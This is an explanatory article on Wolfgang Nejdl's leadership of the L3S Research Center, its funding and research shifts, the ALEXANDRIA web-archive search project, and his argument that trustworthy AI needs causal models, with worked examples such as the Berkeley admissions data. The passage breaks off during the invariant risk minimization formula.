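# Wolfgang Nejdl and the research agenda of the L3S Research Center

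## Nejdl's leadership of L3S and its changing research priorities, 2001 to 2026

Wolfgang Nejdl is a professor of computer science at Leibniz Universität Hannover and a founder of the L3S Research Center, an institute for AI and web research with sites in Hannover and Braunschweig. According to Academia Europaea's *Wolfgang Nejdl*, he was born in Vienna in 1960, earned a doctorate at the city's technical university in 1988, became an associate professor at RWTH Aachen in 1992 and has held his chair in Hannover since 1995. He headed L3S from its founding in 2001 until January 2026.

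In its first projects, L3S built software for university teaching. It then moved towards information retrieval, the study of finding and ranking documents that answer a query, and later towards web science, which treats the web as both a technical and a social system. It now describes its subject as trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is explainable, fair, robust, private, safe and accountable.

L3S stands for "Learning Lab Lower Saxony", which reflects its original purpose. The founding agreement committed the partners to joint projects on innovative learning technologies. This history comes from *Stellungnahme zum Status und zur Entwicklung des Forschungszentrums L3S* (2010), an evaluation by the Wissenschaftsrat, which advises Germany's federal and state governments on research. The founding partners were the universities of Hannover and Braunschweig and Braunschweig's art school, which dropped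 out in 2010. The federal research ministry contributed start-up money from the auction of mobile-phone licences, and the state of Lower Saxony added its own. Together they paid about 2.2 million euros in 2001 and 2.7 million in 2002.

### Who decides what

Under the 2010 rules, a board of three professors from the two universities held most of the formal power. The board drew up the long-term research framework, set priorities for the use of the centre's facilities and money, and had to approve any further project that would use them. It also chose one of its members as executive director, who ran daily business with a full-time managing director while also holding a university professorship.

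The members of L3S are professors whose universities employ and pay them. In 2010, the center had six full members, who met monthly with the board and management. Admitting a new member required the board's unanimous approval and the agreement of both universities' leaders. The state ministry appointed a scientific advisory board, which could comment on strategy but not set it.

The members' assembly seems to have become more influential since then. When L3S changed its executive director in 2026, it reported that the decision was made at the general assembly, which also confirmed the new director's seat on the board. L3S still describes a board of directors led by the executive director, though by 2025 an extended board had added six people to the original three.

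### Learning technology and peer-to-peer networks

The first large project was PADLR, in which Nejdl coordinated a consortium of research groups in Germany, Sweden and the United States. A job advertisement from the time, *Open Ph.D. and Postdoc Positions*, lists the German research ministry and the Wallenberg Foundation as PADLR's funders. The project's core technology was a system called Edutella.

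Nejdl (2002), in *Personalized Access to Distributed Learning Repositories*, started from the fact that each university had its own pool of teaching material and was unlikely to hand control of it to a central server. The alternative was a peer-to-peer network, in which every participant keeps its own files and answers requests from the others. Napster and Gnutella already did this for music. But Gnutella described a file only by its name and path, which is enough for a Madonna song but not for lecture 23 of an algebra course, where a teacher needs to know the topic, the level and the prerequisites.

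Edutella therefore exchanged descriptions, in four steps:

- A university described each item in RDF, a web standard for stating facts about a resource in a form that software can process.
- A user's request went out over the network in a common query language.
- An adapter at each site translated the request into whatever language the local database used.
- The matching descriptions came back, while the material stayed where it was.

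The Hannover group's share of the budget was small by later standards, covering roughly one doctoral student plus travel and overheads. By the end of May 2002 the project had working open-source code, adapters for four query languages and 45 contributors and testers. Two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's applied-research organisation, had adopted it. Nejdl also acknowledged a weakness in the design, which was that peer-to-peer networks without internal organisation work poorly with large numbers of participants.

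L3S followed PADLR with bigger European projects, including PROLEARN, which Nejdl and Wolpers described in *European E-Learning* as joining more than 120 research institutions and companies. Yet by 2010 learning technology played only a minor part in the centre's fundraising. One reason, according to the Wissenschaftsrat's reviewers, was that the subject had become too narrow for a centre with no other disciplines involved. Another, given in the factual part of the Wissenschaftsrat's report, which L3S had checked, was that attractive funding programmes for e-learning no longer existed. Other Hannover institutions took over the e-learning services that L3S had been running.

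Nejdl remained interested in learning technologies after the funding ended. In 2008 he and Peter Brusilovsky were writing the editorials for a new journal, *IEEE Transactions on Learning Technologies*.

### Web search, and how to find the article on a page

Edutella had already addressed a search problem, so searching the open web was a small change. L3S paid for the iSearch project from its basic funds and used it to develop personalised search and better spam detection. PHAROS, an EU project that ended in 2009, produced a search platform for audio and video that used the tags users had attached to recordings. LiWA, which L3S coordinated, covered managing and searching web archives. In 2006, Nejdl founded a company, iSearch IT Solutions, to sell some of the results.

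"Boilerplate detection using shallow text features", a paper from the end of this period by Christian Kohlschütter, Peter Fankhauser and Nejdl, is a good example of the work. It was presented in 2010 at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, according to DBLP's publication list, *Wolfgang Nejdl*. Boilerplate is text on a web page that isn't part of the main content, such as menus, advertisements and copyright lines. It harms search because if a newspaper's menu contains the word "football", every article page on the site contains it too, whatever its subject.

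A person sees at a glance which part of the page is the article. The paper's idea was that a program can get most of the way there without understanding the text or looking at the layout. It cuts the page into blocks of text and takes two simple measurements of each. One is the block's length in words. The other is its link density:

link density = words inside links ÷ all words in the block

On an invented web page, a menu reading "Home Politics Football Culture Weather" has a link density of 1 because all five words are links. A 60-word paragraph with three linked words has a density of 0.05. The program drops the menu because it is short and full of links, and keeps the paragraph because it is long and has few. It also drops a 60-word list of related headlines, because almost all of those words are links.

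Short blocks without links are harder to classify. A copyright notice and a subheading can look identical on both measurements, but the neighbouring blocks help distinguish them because a subheading usually appears next to long paragraphs and a copyright notice next to other short fragments. Kohlschütter, Fankhauser and Nejdl reported accuracy comparable to that of much more elaborate methods with almost no computation, which matters a great deal when the collection is the web.

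It is hard to say how much of this was Nejdl's own work. Kohlschütter is the first author and Nejdl the last, a position computer scientists often reserve for the head of the group. In 2008, the two had already published a related method for dividing up web pages.

### Web science, then AI in society

L3S wrote a web science research programme for 2009 to 2013, and in May 2010 the two universities made that field the centre's official purpose. The programme had five parts: web search, web information management, middleware (the software that connects distributed computers), the future internet, and a "Web of People" covering social networks and user-generated content.

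The Wissenschaftsrat was impressed by L3S's growth and rated its search research excellent, but was not convinced by the programme as a whole. It saw little connection between the half of the centre that worked on network infrastructure and the half that worked on search and applications. It also found that almost everyone at the centre was a computer scientist, although the subject they studied had social, legal and economic consequences. It said L3S could either stay within computer science and concentrate on search, or bring in psychologists, lawyers, economists and sociologists and commit fully to web science.

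The later record looks more like the second option. The fields of L3S's more than 30 members now include economics and sociology, and its projects turned towards the effects of data and algorithms on people. An early example was LivingKnowledge, an EU project worth 292,000 euros a year to L3S from 2009, which developed ways to handle diversity, bias and opinion on the web. The concern then was bias in what people wrote, but ten years later it was mainly bias in the systems themselves, which can learn to repeat the unfairness of past decisions.

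NoBIAS belongs to this later phase. KI-Campus' *Prof. Wolfgang Nejdl* lists it among three European training networks in which Nejdl took part, along with Cleopatra and KnowGraphs. Such networks mainly fund doctoral researchers. In 2020 Nejdl was one of 23 authors of an introductory survey of bias in AI systems, with Eirini Ntoutsi as first author. In 2024 he published a paper with Maryam Badar, Sandipan Sikdar and Marco Fisichella on federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. They sought the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, the points at which improving one necessarily reduces the other. DBLP also lists work on privacy, including a 2021 paper on attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

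SoBigData, by contrast, is research infrastructure. It is a federated European platform on which researchers from many fields can run large experiments on social data in the cloud. According to *Strategy 2030* (L3S, 2025), it aims to make such analysis more efficient, easier to repeat and open to more users. TU Wien's *Wolfgang Nejdl* lists the successor phase, SoBigData++, among Nejdl's projects. His publications from the period include several studies of what Twitter users wrote about migrants and about climate change, which is the kind of research the platform is meant to support.

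Medicine came next and makes up a large part of the publication list after 2020, with papers on heart rhythms, breathing sounds, genes and hospital records.

### What a director can set when others pay

L3S had 25 posts in 2001 and the equivalent of about 71 full-time posts in mid-2010. In May 2025 it reported more than 200 researchers, over 25 professors and annual funding of more than 15 million euros. Institutional funding, the part not awarded through competition, was 2 million euros. L3S researchers had won eight grants from the European Research Council (ERC) within a decade.

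In 2009, outside grants made up about 75 percent of L3S's budget of about 6 million euros. On the 2025 figures, the institutional share is at most 13 percent. L3S grew by winning competitive grants, and the funders set the terms. A director could decide which calls to enter but could not control which subjects the funders supported. The centre first changed its subject after the European Commission lost interest in funding e-learning.

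The Wissenschaftsrat traced the weak coherence it found at L3S in 2010 to this arrangement. Basic funding was low and guaranteed only until 2013, so L3S had strong reason to apply for projects outside its core programme. Every employee was on a fixed-term contract, and all the researchers were doctoral students or postdocs, so few people stayed long enough to carry a line of work from one project to the next.

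L3S distributed even its discretionary research money largely according to its members' success in winning outside grants. In 2009 the state gave L3S 1.4 million euros, of which 513,500 went to administration and 886,500 to preparatory research. The latter was the only research money that L3S could steer. It divided this sum among its members by a formula based half on the grants they had already won, a quarter on their publications and a quarter on new grants in the current year. Success with outside funders therefore determined who received three quarters of the sum, some 665,000 euros.

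The centre had chosen this part of the constraint itself, and the formula left some room for steering. A euro from the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds basic research, counted three times as much as a euro from industry, and a euro from the EU counted twice as much. The advisory board had asked for more DFG money, and L3S raised it from 424,000 euros in 2006 to 518,000 in 2009. This increase was small compared with the 1.9 million euros that came from the EU in 2008 alone.

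Nejdl also had influence as the centre's most successful fundraiser. Between 2006 and 2008, the group working on access to information brought in 5.9 million of the centre's 11.4 million euros in grants. The Wissenschaftsrat noted that the area run by the head of L3S stood out in both funding and publications, and warned that the centre's survival depended too heavily on one person. It gave no name, but Nejdl was head at the time. The priorities of L3S in those years were largely the subjects for which Nejdl's group could win money, regardless of the board's framework.

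The eight ERC grants in ten years suggest that L3S attracted and kept strong researchers. They are much weaker evidence that its leadership planned the research agenda, because the European Research Council awards them to individual researchers for projects of their own design. Nejdl held one from 2014 to 2019 for ALEXANDRIA, a project on searching web archives.

### The 2026 handover

On 16 January 2026, L3S (2026) announced that Bodo Rosenhahn, already one of its directors, had succeeded Nejdl as executive director. Nejdl stays on the three-person board with Rosenhahn and Wolf-Tilo Balke, who is to strengthen the ties between Hannover and Braunschweig.

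In its announcement, L3S credits Nejdl with turning it into an internationally recognised centre for AI research, securing its institutional funding and establishing its main research priorities. This is the centre's own tribute, but the claim about funding has some independent support, since a grant of 2 million euros a year succeeded the basic grant that was due to run out in 2013. The research priorities are harder to credit to one person because the centre's funders probably influenced them too.

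Nejdl's own summary, in a statement that L3S published, was narrower. He took pride in the centre's work on information retrieval, its attention to the web as a "historical, semantic, and societal artifact" and its partnerships across Europe, and named medical AI and large language models as the most exciting current work. He did not mention learning technology, the reason for the first L in the centre's name.

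## ALEXANDRIA: making web archives searchable

ALEXANDRIA, the project for which Nejdl held his ERC grant, set out to make web archives, which are collections of dated copies of web pages, searchable by subject and date. The largest web archive belongs to the Internet Archive, a non-profit in California that has been saving pages since 1996. The public uses it through the Wayback Machine, where a reader types in a page's address and picks from a calendar of the dates on which the archive copied it. This is little use to someone who wants to know what people were writing about a subject in 2003 but does not know which websites existed then.

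One difficulty is that an archive may hold hundreds of versions of one page, and the differences that matter can be tiny. Holzmann and Risse (2017), in *Accessing Web Archives from Different Perspectives with Potential Synergies*, give the example of a single deleted word that reverses the meaning of a sentence. A new page layout is far less important, even though it changes much more of the file.

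Ranking is the other difficulty. Search engines learn which results are good from what millions of users search for and click on, and archives have no comparable records. *How to Search the Internet Archive Without Indexing It* (Kanhabua, Kemkes and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2009 the Internet Archive tried full-text search on its first five years of pages, but the ranking was poor and the results were full of spam.

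### The grant and its data

The grant ran from 1 March 2014 to 28 February 2019, according to Up2Europe's *Foundations for Temporal Retrieval, Exploration and Analytics in Web Archives*, a listing of EU projects. L3S's *Big Data and the Lost Web* (2018) names Avishek Anand as head of the project at the centre, so Nejdl seems to have handed him at least some of the daily management.

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, in the EU's database of research projects, divides the work into four strands:

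- indexing archived pages by the people, places and events they mention, and using them to improve reference works such as Wikipedia
- bringing together material from social networks
- ranking documents by time as well as by subject
- helping groups of researchers to explore an archive together

The main data were the Internet Archive's copies of the German and British web. CORDIS dates both collections from 1998 to 2013, while Kanhabua and colleagues say the German one starts in 1996. The German collection holds 5.51 billion captures, each a copy of one page on one date, and takes up 80 terabytes, including images. Its size alone made it useful for studying the web's growth. Holzmann and Risse report that popular German websites doubled in volume every two years.

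### Letting Bing do the ranking

The cheapest way to search an archive is to leave it unindexed and borrow someone else's ranking. Nattiya Kanhabua of Aalborg University, Nejdl and four other L3S researchers built a prototype, ArchiveSearch, that does this with Microsoft's search engine Bing:

1. As the user types a name, the system suggests matching Wikipedia entries in English or German, with the most-read entries first.
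2. It sends the chosen name to Bing and receives a ranked list of pages on the current web.
3. It looks up each address in the Wayback Machine and retrieves the dates of the first and last captures.
4. The user gets the list with two links for each result, one to the live page and one to the archived copies.

The design works only if the archive holds the pages that Bing returns. To check this, Kanhabua and colleagues sorted English Wikipedia entries by readership, took samples of 1,000 at different points in the list and searched for each sampled entry. They then counted how many results had an archived copy.

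| Readership rank of the entries | Archived, first page of results | Archived, fifth page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| 100,001 to 101,000 | 81% | 66% |
| 1,000,001 to 1,001,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 4,000,001 to 4,001,000 | 29% | 41% |

Coverage is very good for well-known subjects. It was much lower for Ellison Quirk, an Australian local politician born in 1866. The archive held 32 percent of the top 50 results for him, and only about a fifth of those 50 were about him.

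These percentages measure how many of today's results have an archived copy. They don't measure how much of the archive a user can reach this way, which is a harder question. The main reason for having an archive is to keep pages that have vanished, but a page that disappeared from the web in 2005 cannot be in Bing's results ten years later, however important it once was.

To estimate the loss, the team ran a second experiment with 300 popular queries in June 2015, August 2015 and January 2016. About 47 percent of the top 100 results had dropped out after two months, and 60 percent after seven. For Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, more than 80 percent of the results were news, and the lists from different dates shared on average only 24 percent of their pages. A researcher using ArchiveSearch in January 2016 to study the start of Trump's campaign would have missed most of the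 coverage that Bing had ranked highest the previous June.

The route works better for people who are no longer in the news. Human assessors rated 97.6 percent of the German results for Pablo Picasso as relevant over the long term, against 37.5 percent for Elon Musk. Kanhabua and colleagues openly sacrificed recall (the share of all relevant pages that the system finds) for high precision (the share of returned pages that are relevant). They planned to train their own ranking model on Bing's results so that it could later rank pages that Bing no longer listed.

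### Ranking pages by the links of their time

The pages people pointed to in 2005 are a better guide to what mattered that year. Helge Holzmann and Anand first took that evidence from Delicious, a website where users saved and tagged bookmarks. *Tempas* (Holzmann and Anand, 2017) describes their search engine, which finds the pages that users had most often given a certain tag in a chosen period. It then opens a copy from that period in the Wayback Machine.

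In *On the Applicability of Delicious for Temporal Search on Web Archives* (2017), Holzmann, Nejdl and Anand compared the method with records of real searches on AOL and MSN. They found good recall but did not evaluate the precision of the ranking. Delicious was also a poor source because, as Holzmann and Risse note, the available data covered only 2003 to 2011 and leaned heavily towards technology.

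The second version of Tempas, presented in *Exploring Web Archives Through Temporal Anchor Texts* (Holzmann, Nejdl and Anand, 2017), searches the anchor text of the archive's own links. Anchor text is the clickable words of a link, which often describe the page it leads to. The system extracts the links from archived pages and stores each link's anchor text, target address and date. When a user enters some words and a period, it selects the links from that period whose anchor text matches and ranks the target pages by how many websites linked to them in this way. This avoids indexing the full text of the pages, which would take a great deal of computing for an archive of this size.

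Holzmann and Risse illustrate this with a search for Barack Obama. For a period before his presidency, Tempas returns his website as a senator. For a recent period, it returns his current website and social media accounts. The results change because Tempas counts different links for each period. In a hypothetical example, if 300 websites linked to his Senate site under his name in the earlier period and 20 linked to a personal site, the Senate site would rank first. If 50 linked to the Senate site and 5,000 to the personal site in the later period, the personal site would rank first.

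Earlier research on the live web gave good reason to expect this to work. In the findings Holzmann and Risse summarise, anchor text was twice as effective as page content for finding a particular website. The Internet Archive also added an anchor-text search to the Wayback Machine in 2016, but it covered only home pages and did not let users choose a time period.

Holzmann, Nejdl and Anand also tried the method on a question with a known answer, whether restaurant prices in Germany rose when the euro came in. They used their search results to gather thousands of archived pages, and the prices on those pages had gone up, as Germany's Federal Statistical Office had already found offline. The agreement is encouraging, but a single well-known price rise is a fairly easy test.

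Counting links favors prominent pages. A personal blog may be the best surviving record of an event and still rank near the bottom because hardly anyone linked to it. Gaps in the archive make this worse, since a link counts only if the archive saved the page that contained it.

The dates are also inexact. An archive records when its crawler, the program that collects the pages, visited a page, which may be long after someone wrote it. A link added in 1999 may first appear in a copy from 2002. On an abandoned page, a link neglected for years can seem current whenever the crawler returns. Such errors can be tolerable in a search covering several years, but they make a search for a particular week unreliable.

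### Searching for kinds of people and things

ArchiveSearch and Tempas need a name or phrase to start from. A historian who wants articles about New York lawyers born in Brooklyn may not know any of their names, and the articles are unlikely to mention where the lawyers were born.

Fafalios, Holzmann and colleagues (2018), in *Building and Querying Semantic Layers for Web Archives*, dealt with this by adding a layer of structured facts on top of the archive. Nejdl was one of the authors, and the method drew on two of his older subjects. The facts are in RDF, the standard that Edutella had used for teaching material, and the first step is to remove boilerplate:

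1. A program extracts the main text of each page, without menus and templates.
2. A second program looks for names in the text and matches each one to an entry in DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia.
3. The system stores statements such as "this article, published on this date, mentions this person".
4. A query combines those statements with what DBpedia says about the person.

The query about Brooklyn-born lawyers takes birthplaces from DBpedia and articles from the layer. In a collection of about 1.46 million *New York Times* articles, it returned 47 articles from June 1989 that mentioned five different lawyers. The layer can also be used to follow a subject over time. The number of articles per year that mention Nelson Mandela jumps in 1990, the year he was released from prison.

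To evaluate the method, Fafalios and colleagues wrote 20 requests of this type, each for a set period, and compared the results of the structured queries with those of two keyword search systems. These were Google News, restricted to the newspaper's website, and HistDiv, which Jaspreet Singh, Nejdl and Anand had designed for historians searching news archives. In total, the structured queries returned 332 articles, of which 278 were relevant. Google News found three relevant articles and HistDiv found thirteen.

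The gap is so wide partly because the keyword systems got one attempt each, with a description such as "African-American film producer" and no names. Fafalios and colleagues acknowledge that a person could first look up the producers and then search for them one by one, but add that this becomes impractical when there are many names. So the experiment shows that the layer saves a great deal of work on questions about categories, but it provides little evidence about searches in which the user already has a name.

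Most of the 54 wrong results came from confusing one name with another. A request for Australian cricketers returned 11 articles, and only one was relevant. For example, the program mistook John Dyson, a deputy mayor of New York, for a cricketer of the same name. A request for video-game consoles went wrong in 13 of 15 cases. A stricter threshold for accepting a match would remove some of these errors but also lose correct results.

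Searches can also go wrong because DBpedia's information may not match the period being searched. If it lists a basketball team's current players, a query about an earlier season will include people who had not yet joined and may leave out those who had retired. The evaluation used newspaper articles, which have publication dates, so it did not have to deal with the uncertain dates of web crawls. Fafalios and colleagues also built a layer for a web archive about the Occupy protests of 2011 and 2012, but did not test the accuracy of searches on it.

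### ArchiveSpark and the small files

ArchiveSpark, a program that extracts a manageable collection from a large archive, made the Occupy layer possible. Holzmann, Goel and Anand developed it with the Internet Archive and described it in *ArchiveSpark* (2016). Nejdl was not an author of the paper.

Archives usually store pages in large files and use much smaller index files to locate them. Each line of an index describes one capture, giving its address, date, file type and starting position in the large file. For the German web, the index is 2.3 terabytes uncompressed, while the text alone is 36 terabytes even when compressed.

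ArchiveSpark does as much filtering as it can with the index. A researcher who wants German news pages from 2005 can filter by address, date and type, which removes images and videos before ArchiveSpark opens any large files. It then goes straight to the remaining pages and runs the researcher's chosen analysis, such as extracting titles or finding names. In benchmarks, Holzmann and colleagues found it faster than the alternatives, and it needed no separate database. Holzmann and Risse list Warcbase, a rival tool for web archives, and plain Spark, the general data-processing software that ArchiveSpark runs on, among the systems it outperformed.

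The gain is largest when the filter removes most of the archive. It shrinks when a researcher needs the content of nearly every page, because the program then has to open the large files anyway. The Occupy collection has about 9.1 million captures in 475 gigabytes of compressed files. Building its layer took 24 hours on a cluster of 25 machines, and the step that needed the most computation was recognising the names in the text.

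### Wikipedia, Twitter and shared collections

Part of the project used old news articles to improve Wikipedia, where many statements have an outdated citation or none. According to CORDIS, the team developed methods for suggesting suitable articles from news collections and for finding news that would add an important new fact to an entry. In the same report, the team says that other groups took up the subject and that it continued to work with Wikimedia researchers. This is the project's own account of its influence, though others can check the follow-up work by outside groups.

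The team had collected more than five years of tweets, but a tweet can identify its author even without a name attached. To protect privacy, they released the collection, TweetsKB, as fully anonymised metadata and semantic information, such as which people or events a tweet mentions.

A good deal of research is still possible with data of this kind. Fafalios and colleagues used a separate set of 1.36 million tweets from American newspapers to measure how much attention a person received each month:

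popularity = tweets that mention the person ÷ all tweets in that month

This doesn't require a tweet's wording or author, but researchers studying irony or how an argument developed need both and have to retrieve them from Twitter.

In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data. Collections like TweetsKB became more valuable as records of earlier years, but research groups could no longer extend them for free, and it became harder to check an anonymised entry against the original tweet. The project had met the same problem with Delicious, where the available data stopped in 2011, and ArchiveSearch also depended on an outside service, Bing.

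ArchiveWeb, by Fernando, Marenzi, Nejdl and Kalyani, is part of the work on collaboration. It lets a group search together, share what they find and add websites to a common archive. A companion tool, LogCanvas, shows the group's search history so members can see what others have already tried.

### Use after the grant

In 2018 L3S still described ArchiveSearch and Tempas as prototypes under development. It was also offering its web-archive work to researchers across Europe through SoBigData. It called ArchiveSpark one of the most frequently used tools of its kind. ArchiveSpark probably had the best prospects of the three, because it works with the file formats that archives already use and had the Internet Archive as a partner. In its listing for Holzmann's talk *ALEXANDRIA*, the German National Library gives both L3S and the Internet Archive as the speaker's affiliations.

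Unlike ALEXANDRIA, most web archives used full-text indexes. *Full-Text and URL Search Over Web Archives* (Costa, 2021) reports that full-text and URL search had become the usual ways to access web archives, and the ones users preferred. A full-text index is practical for a national archive or a collection on one topic. Relying on links and borrowed rankings makes most sense for the largest archives, above all the Internet Archive.

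The ideas lasted longer in research than in public services. Holzmann and Nejdl wrote a general chapter on web archives for Gomes, Demidova and colleagues' *The Past Web* (2021), and a tool for querying semantic layers appeared the same year. Researchers were still citing the paper on anchor texts in 2023, including in a study on detecting phishing websites, but it had only nine downloads from its publisher's library in the twelve months to February 2025.

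## Nejdl's argument that trustworthy AI needs causal models

On 12 May 2023, four years after ALEXANDRIA ended, Nejdl gave a lecture at TU Wien titled *On the Role of Causality for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that many of the faults that make AI hard to trust arise because models learn which things occur together, but not which things cause which. He spoke at the second symposium of CAIML, the university's centre for AI and machine learning.

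The lecture drew on *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija et al., 2023), a survey from February of that year that covers causal methods for five aspects of trustworthy AI. Nejdl is the last of its twelve authors, but they state that all contributed equally and that the order of names is random. The lecture is therefore the better guide to his own views. He had taken up the subject by 2022, the year DBLP lists for his solo conference contribution, "Causal Inference: Why We Should Care".

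Both the lecture's abstract and the review open with the claim that state-of-the-art models largely lack an understanding of cause and effect. That claim was about the systems of early 2023, and models have become far more capable since. But the argument depends less on a model's ability than on what its training rewards.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Nejdl began with a correlation between stork numbers and human births, which is statistically significant (p = 0.008) even though storks do not deliver babies. A model trained only to predict births would use stork numbers, and its predictions would be good as long as new data resembled the old.

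The lecture's main evidence came from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, yet the classifier labels it differently. Ilyas and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the classifier is responding to faint patterns that do accompany a label in the training data but that people cannot perceive, rather than malfunctioning. They illustrated this with a fable about the Nets, an alien race who spend their lives sorting tiny images that mean nothing to them. To a Net, a pattern called a GAB indicates a "4", so a Net reads a picture of a "2" with a GAB added as a "4".

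From this Nejdl reasoned as follows:

1. Training data contain robust features, which people usually rely on, and non-robust features, which predict well but which a small disturbance can destroy.
2. Ordinary training uses both, because it rewards only correct predictions.
3. A post-hoc explanation, produced by a separate method after training, has to describe what the model used. If that includes non-robust features, no one can explain them to a human.
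4. Interpretability and causality therefore have to come in during training.

Nejdl called post-hoc explanation "less useful", not useless. The earlier steps of his argument also give a reason to change how models learn, but not to choose causal models in particular, as the last step does. Adversarial training, which he mentioned himself, disturbs the non-robust features until they no longer help, and it needs no causal graph. Ganguly and colleagues are less strict than Nejdl, expecting trustworthy AI to need either models that are causal by design or causal methods for explaining ordinary models afterwards.

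Near the end, Nejdl said that for people and AI to interact successfully, AI must be "transparent, explainable, robust and human-centered". "Human-centered" here means that AI supports people's decisions and stays under their direction. The L3S projects he listed under this heading included NoBIAS and CAIMed, which applies causal methods to medicine.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. The arrows never form a loop. Three small patterns make up every larger graph:

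- In a chain, X → Y → Z, the middle variable is a mediator, through which the cause acts. Citrus fruit supplies vitamin C, and vitamin C prevents scurvy.
- In a fork, Y ← X → Z, the shared cause is a confounder. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, and the probable reason is that prosperity raises both.
- In a collider, Y → X ← Z, two causes meet in one effect.

These patterns matter because analysts often control for a variable by comparing only cases in which it has the same value. Controlling for the middle variable removes the association between the outer two in a chain or a fork, but creates one in a collider. Suppose a school admits pupils who are good at either mathematics or music, and the two talents are unrelated in the population. Among its pupils, those who are poor at music must be good at mathematics, so the talents will appear negatively related.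 Controlling for as many variables as possible can therefore make an analysis worse.

The graph also distinguishes kinds of question, which Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, arranges on a ladder with three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. An example from the first rung is "How likely is recovery among people who took the drug?" and one from the second is "How likely is recovery if we give people the drug?" An example from the third is whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Ganguly and colleagues place most machine learning on the first rung.

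### The back-door formula

An experiment answers the second question directly, because chance decides who gets the drug. Without an experiment, the back-door formula can sometimes answer it from existing records:

P(Y | do(T=t)) = Σₓ P(Y | t, x) P(x)

Here T is the treatment, Y the outcome and x a value of the confounder. The term do(T=t) means that someone sets the treatment to t rather than just observing it. The formula averages the outcome across levels of the confounder, weighting each level by its share of the whole population.

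In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a disease, half mildly and half severely, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90% | 400 | 80% |
| Severe | 400 | 50% | 100 | 40% |
| All | 500 | 58% | 500 | 72% |

The drug appears to do harm, since 58 percent of treated patients recovered against 72 percent of the others. But it raises recovery by ten points in both groups. The formula gives each group its true weight of one half:

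- everyone treated: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 percent
- no one treated: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60 percent

The formula is named after back-door paths, which run from treatment to outcome but start with an arrow pointing into the treatment, as the path through severity does here. The formula is valid if the chosen variables block every such path and include nothing that the treatment affects. Patients at every level of severity must also have had some chance of receiving each treatment.

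### Explaining and correcting a model

The five dimensions in the review are interpretability, fairness, robustness, privacy, and safety and accountability. Ganguly and colleagues took them from TAILOR, an EU network for trustworthy AI.

For interpretability, one of their examples is causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to language models. A researcher intervenes on one part of the network and measures how much of the input's effect on the output passes through that part, the mediator. Vig and colleagues traced gender-biased predictions to a small set of neurons and attention heads (components that relate words to one another) in the middle layers. Such interventions give much better evidence than a correlation between a neuron and a biased answer. Ganguly and colleagues add that researchers still do not understand well how such bias arises or how best to counteract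 it. The method is also post-hoc, meaning that it is applied to a finished model.

The basic causal standard in fairness research is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would have been equally likely had the person's race or gender been different. This standard can be too strict because it treats every influence of race on the outcome as unfair. In the review's example of university admissions, a direct effect of race is unfair, but an effect through the applicant's qualifications is fair. Silvia Chiappa's method corrects only the information that travels along the unfair paths. According to Ganguly and colleagues, it predicts better than methods that remove all of the effects.

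Someone has to decide which paths are fair. Many people would dispute the review's own choice, since unequal schooling can affect qualifications.

### Berkeley admissions

Nejdl's fairness example in Vienna was graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell studied the applications for autumn 1973 in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). Berkeley had admitted about 44 percent of 8,442 men and 35 percent of 4,321 women. The gap looked like discrimination, but it largely disappeared within departments. Statistics textbooks often reprint the figures for the six largest:

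| Department | Men applying | Admitted | Women applying | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments. Yet across all six, 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women were admitted, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. About half of the men had applied to A or B, which were easy to get into, compared with only 7 percent of the women.

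Weighting each department by its share of all applicants, as in the drug example, gives admission rates of 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. But the causal graph is different here. Severity was a confounder because it came before the treatment and influenced it, whereas department is a mediator because it comes between gender and admission (gender → department → admission). Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it. The comparison of 39 with 43 percent therefore estimates only the direct effect of gender, while the comparison of 45 with 30 percent also includes the effect of where women applied.

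Nejdl concluded that, on a proper analysis, "there was no evidence of discrimination against women in the admission process". That follows only if choice of department is a legitimate reason for different outcomes. His next slide introduced the concept needed to state this condition, which is Kilbertus and colleagues' "resolving" variable. The sensitive attribute influences such a variable in a way that people accept as unbiased. Kilbertus and colleagues find no unresolved discrimination when every path from the attribute to the outcome runs through a resolving variable.

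The admission records cannot show whether department is a resolving variable. The case for treating it as one is that applicants chose their own departments, and each department could judge only those who applied. But Bickel and colleagues themselves suggested that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. Just before the example, Nejdl had said that discrimination often results from biases ingrained in social and economic structures, which is a reason to count that steering as part of the problem.

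The estimate of the direct effect also assumes that department is not a collider. If academic preparation influences both where people apply and whether they get in, department is a collider between gender and preparation, and comparing men and women within a department could mislead. The few women who applied to department A may have been exceptionally well prepared, in which case even an 82 percent admission rate could conceal some bias against them.

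### Invariant risk minimization

Robustness means that a model keeps working when its inputs change. Nejdl presented a method for this from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019). *Invariant Risk Minimization* starts with the example of a classifier trained on images in which most cows are on green pasture and most camels are in deserts, so it fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

Their remedy is to keep data from different places or conditions apart during training. If 80 percent of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90 percent in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. The link between cows and the shape of a cow should be the same in both. The method looks for a representation of the data, Φ, on which a single classifier, w, is the best possible one in every environment e:

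minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each environment separately

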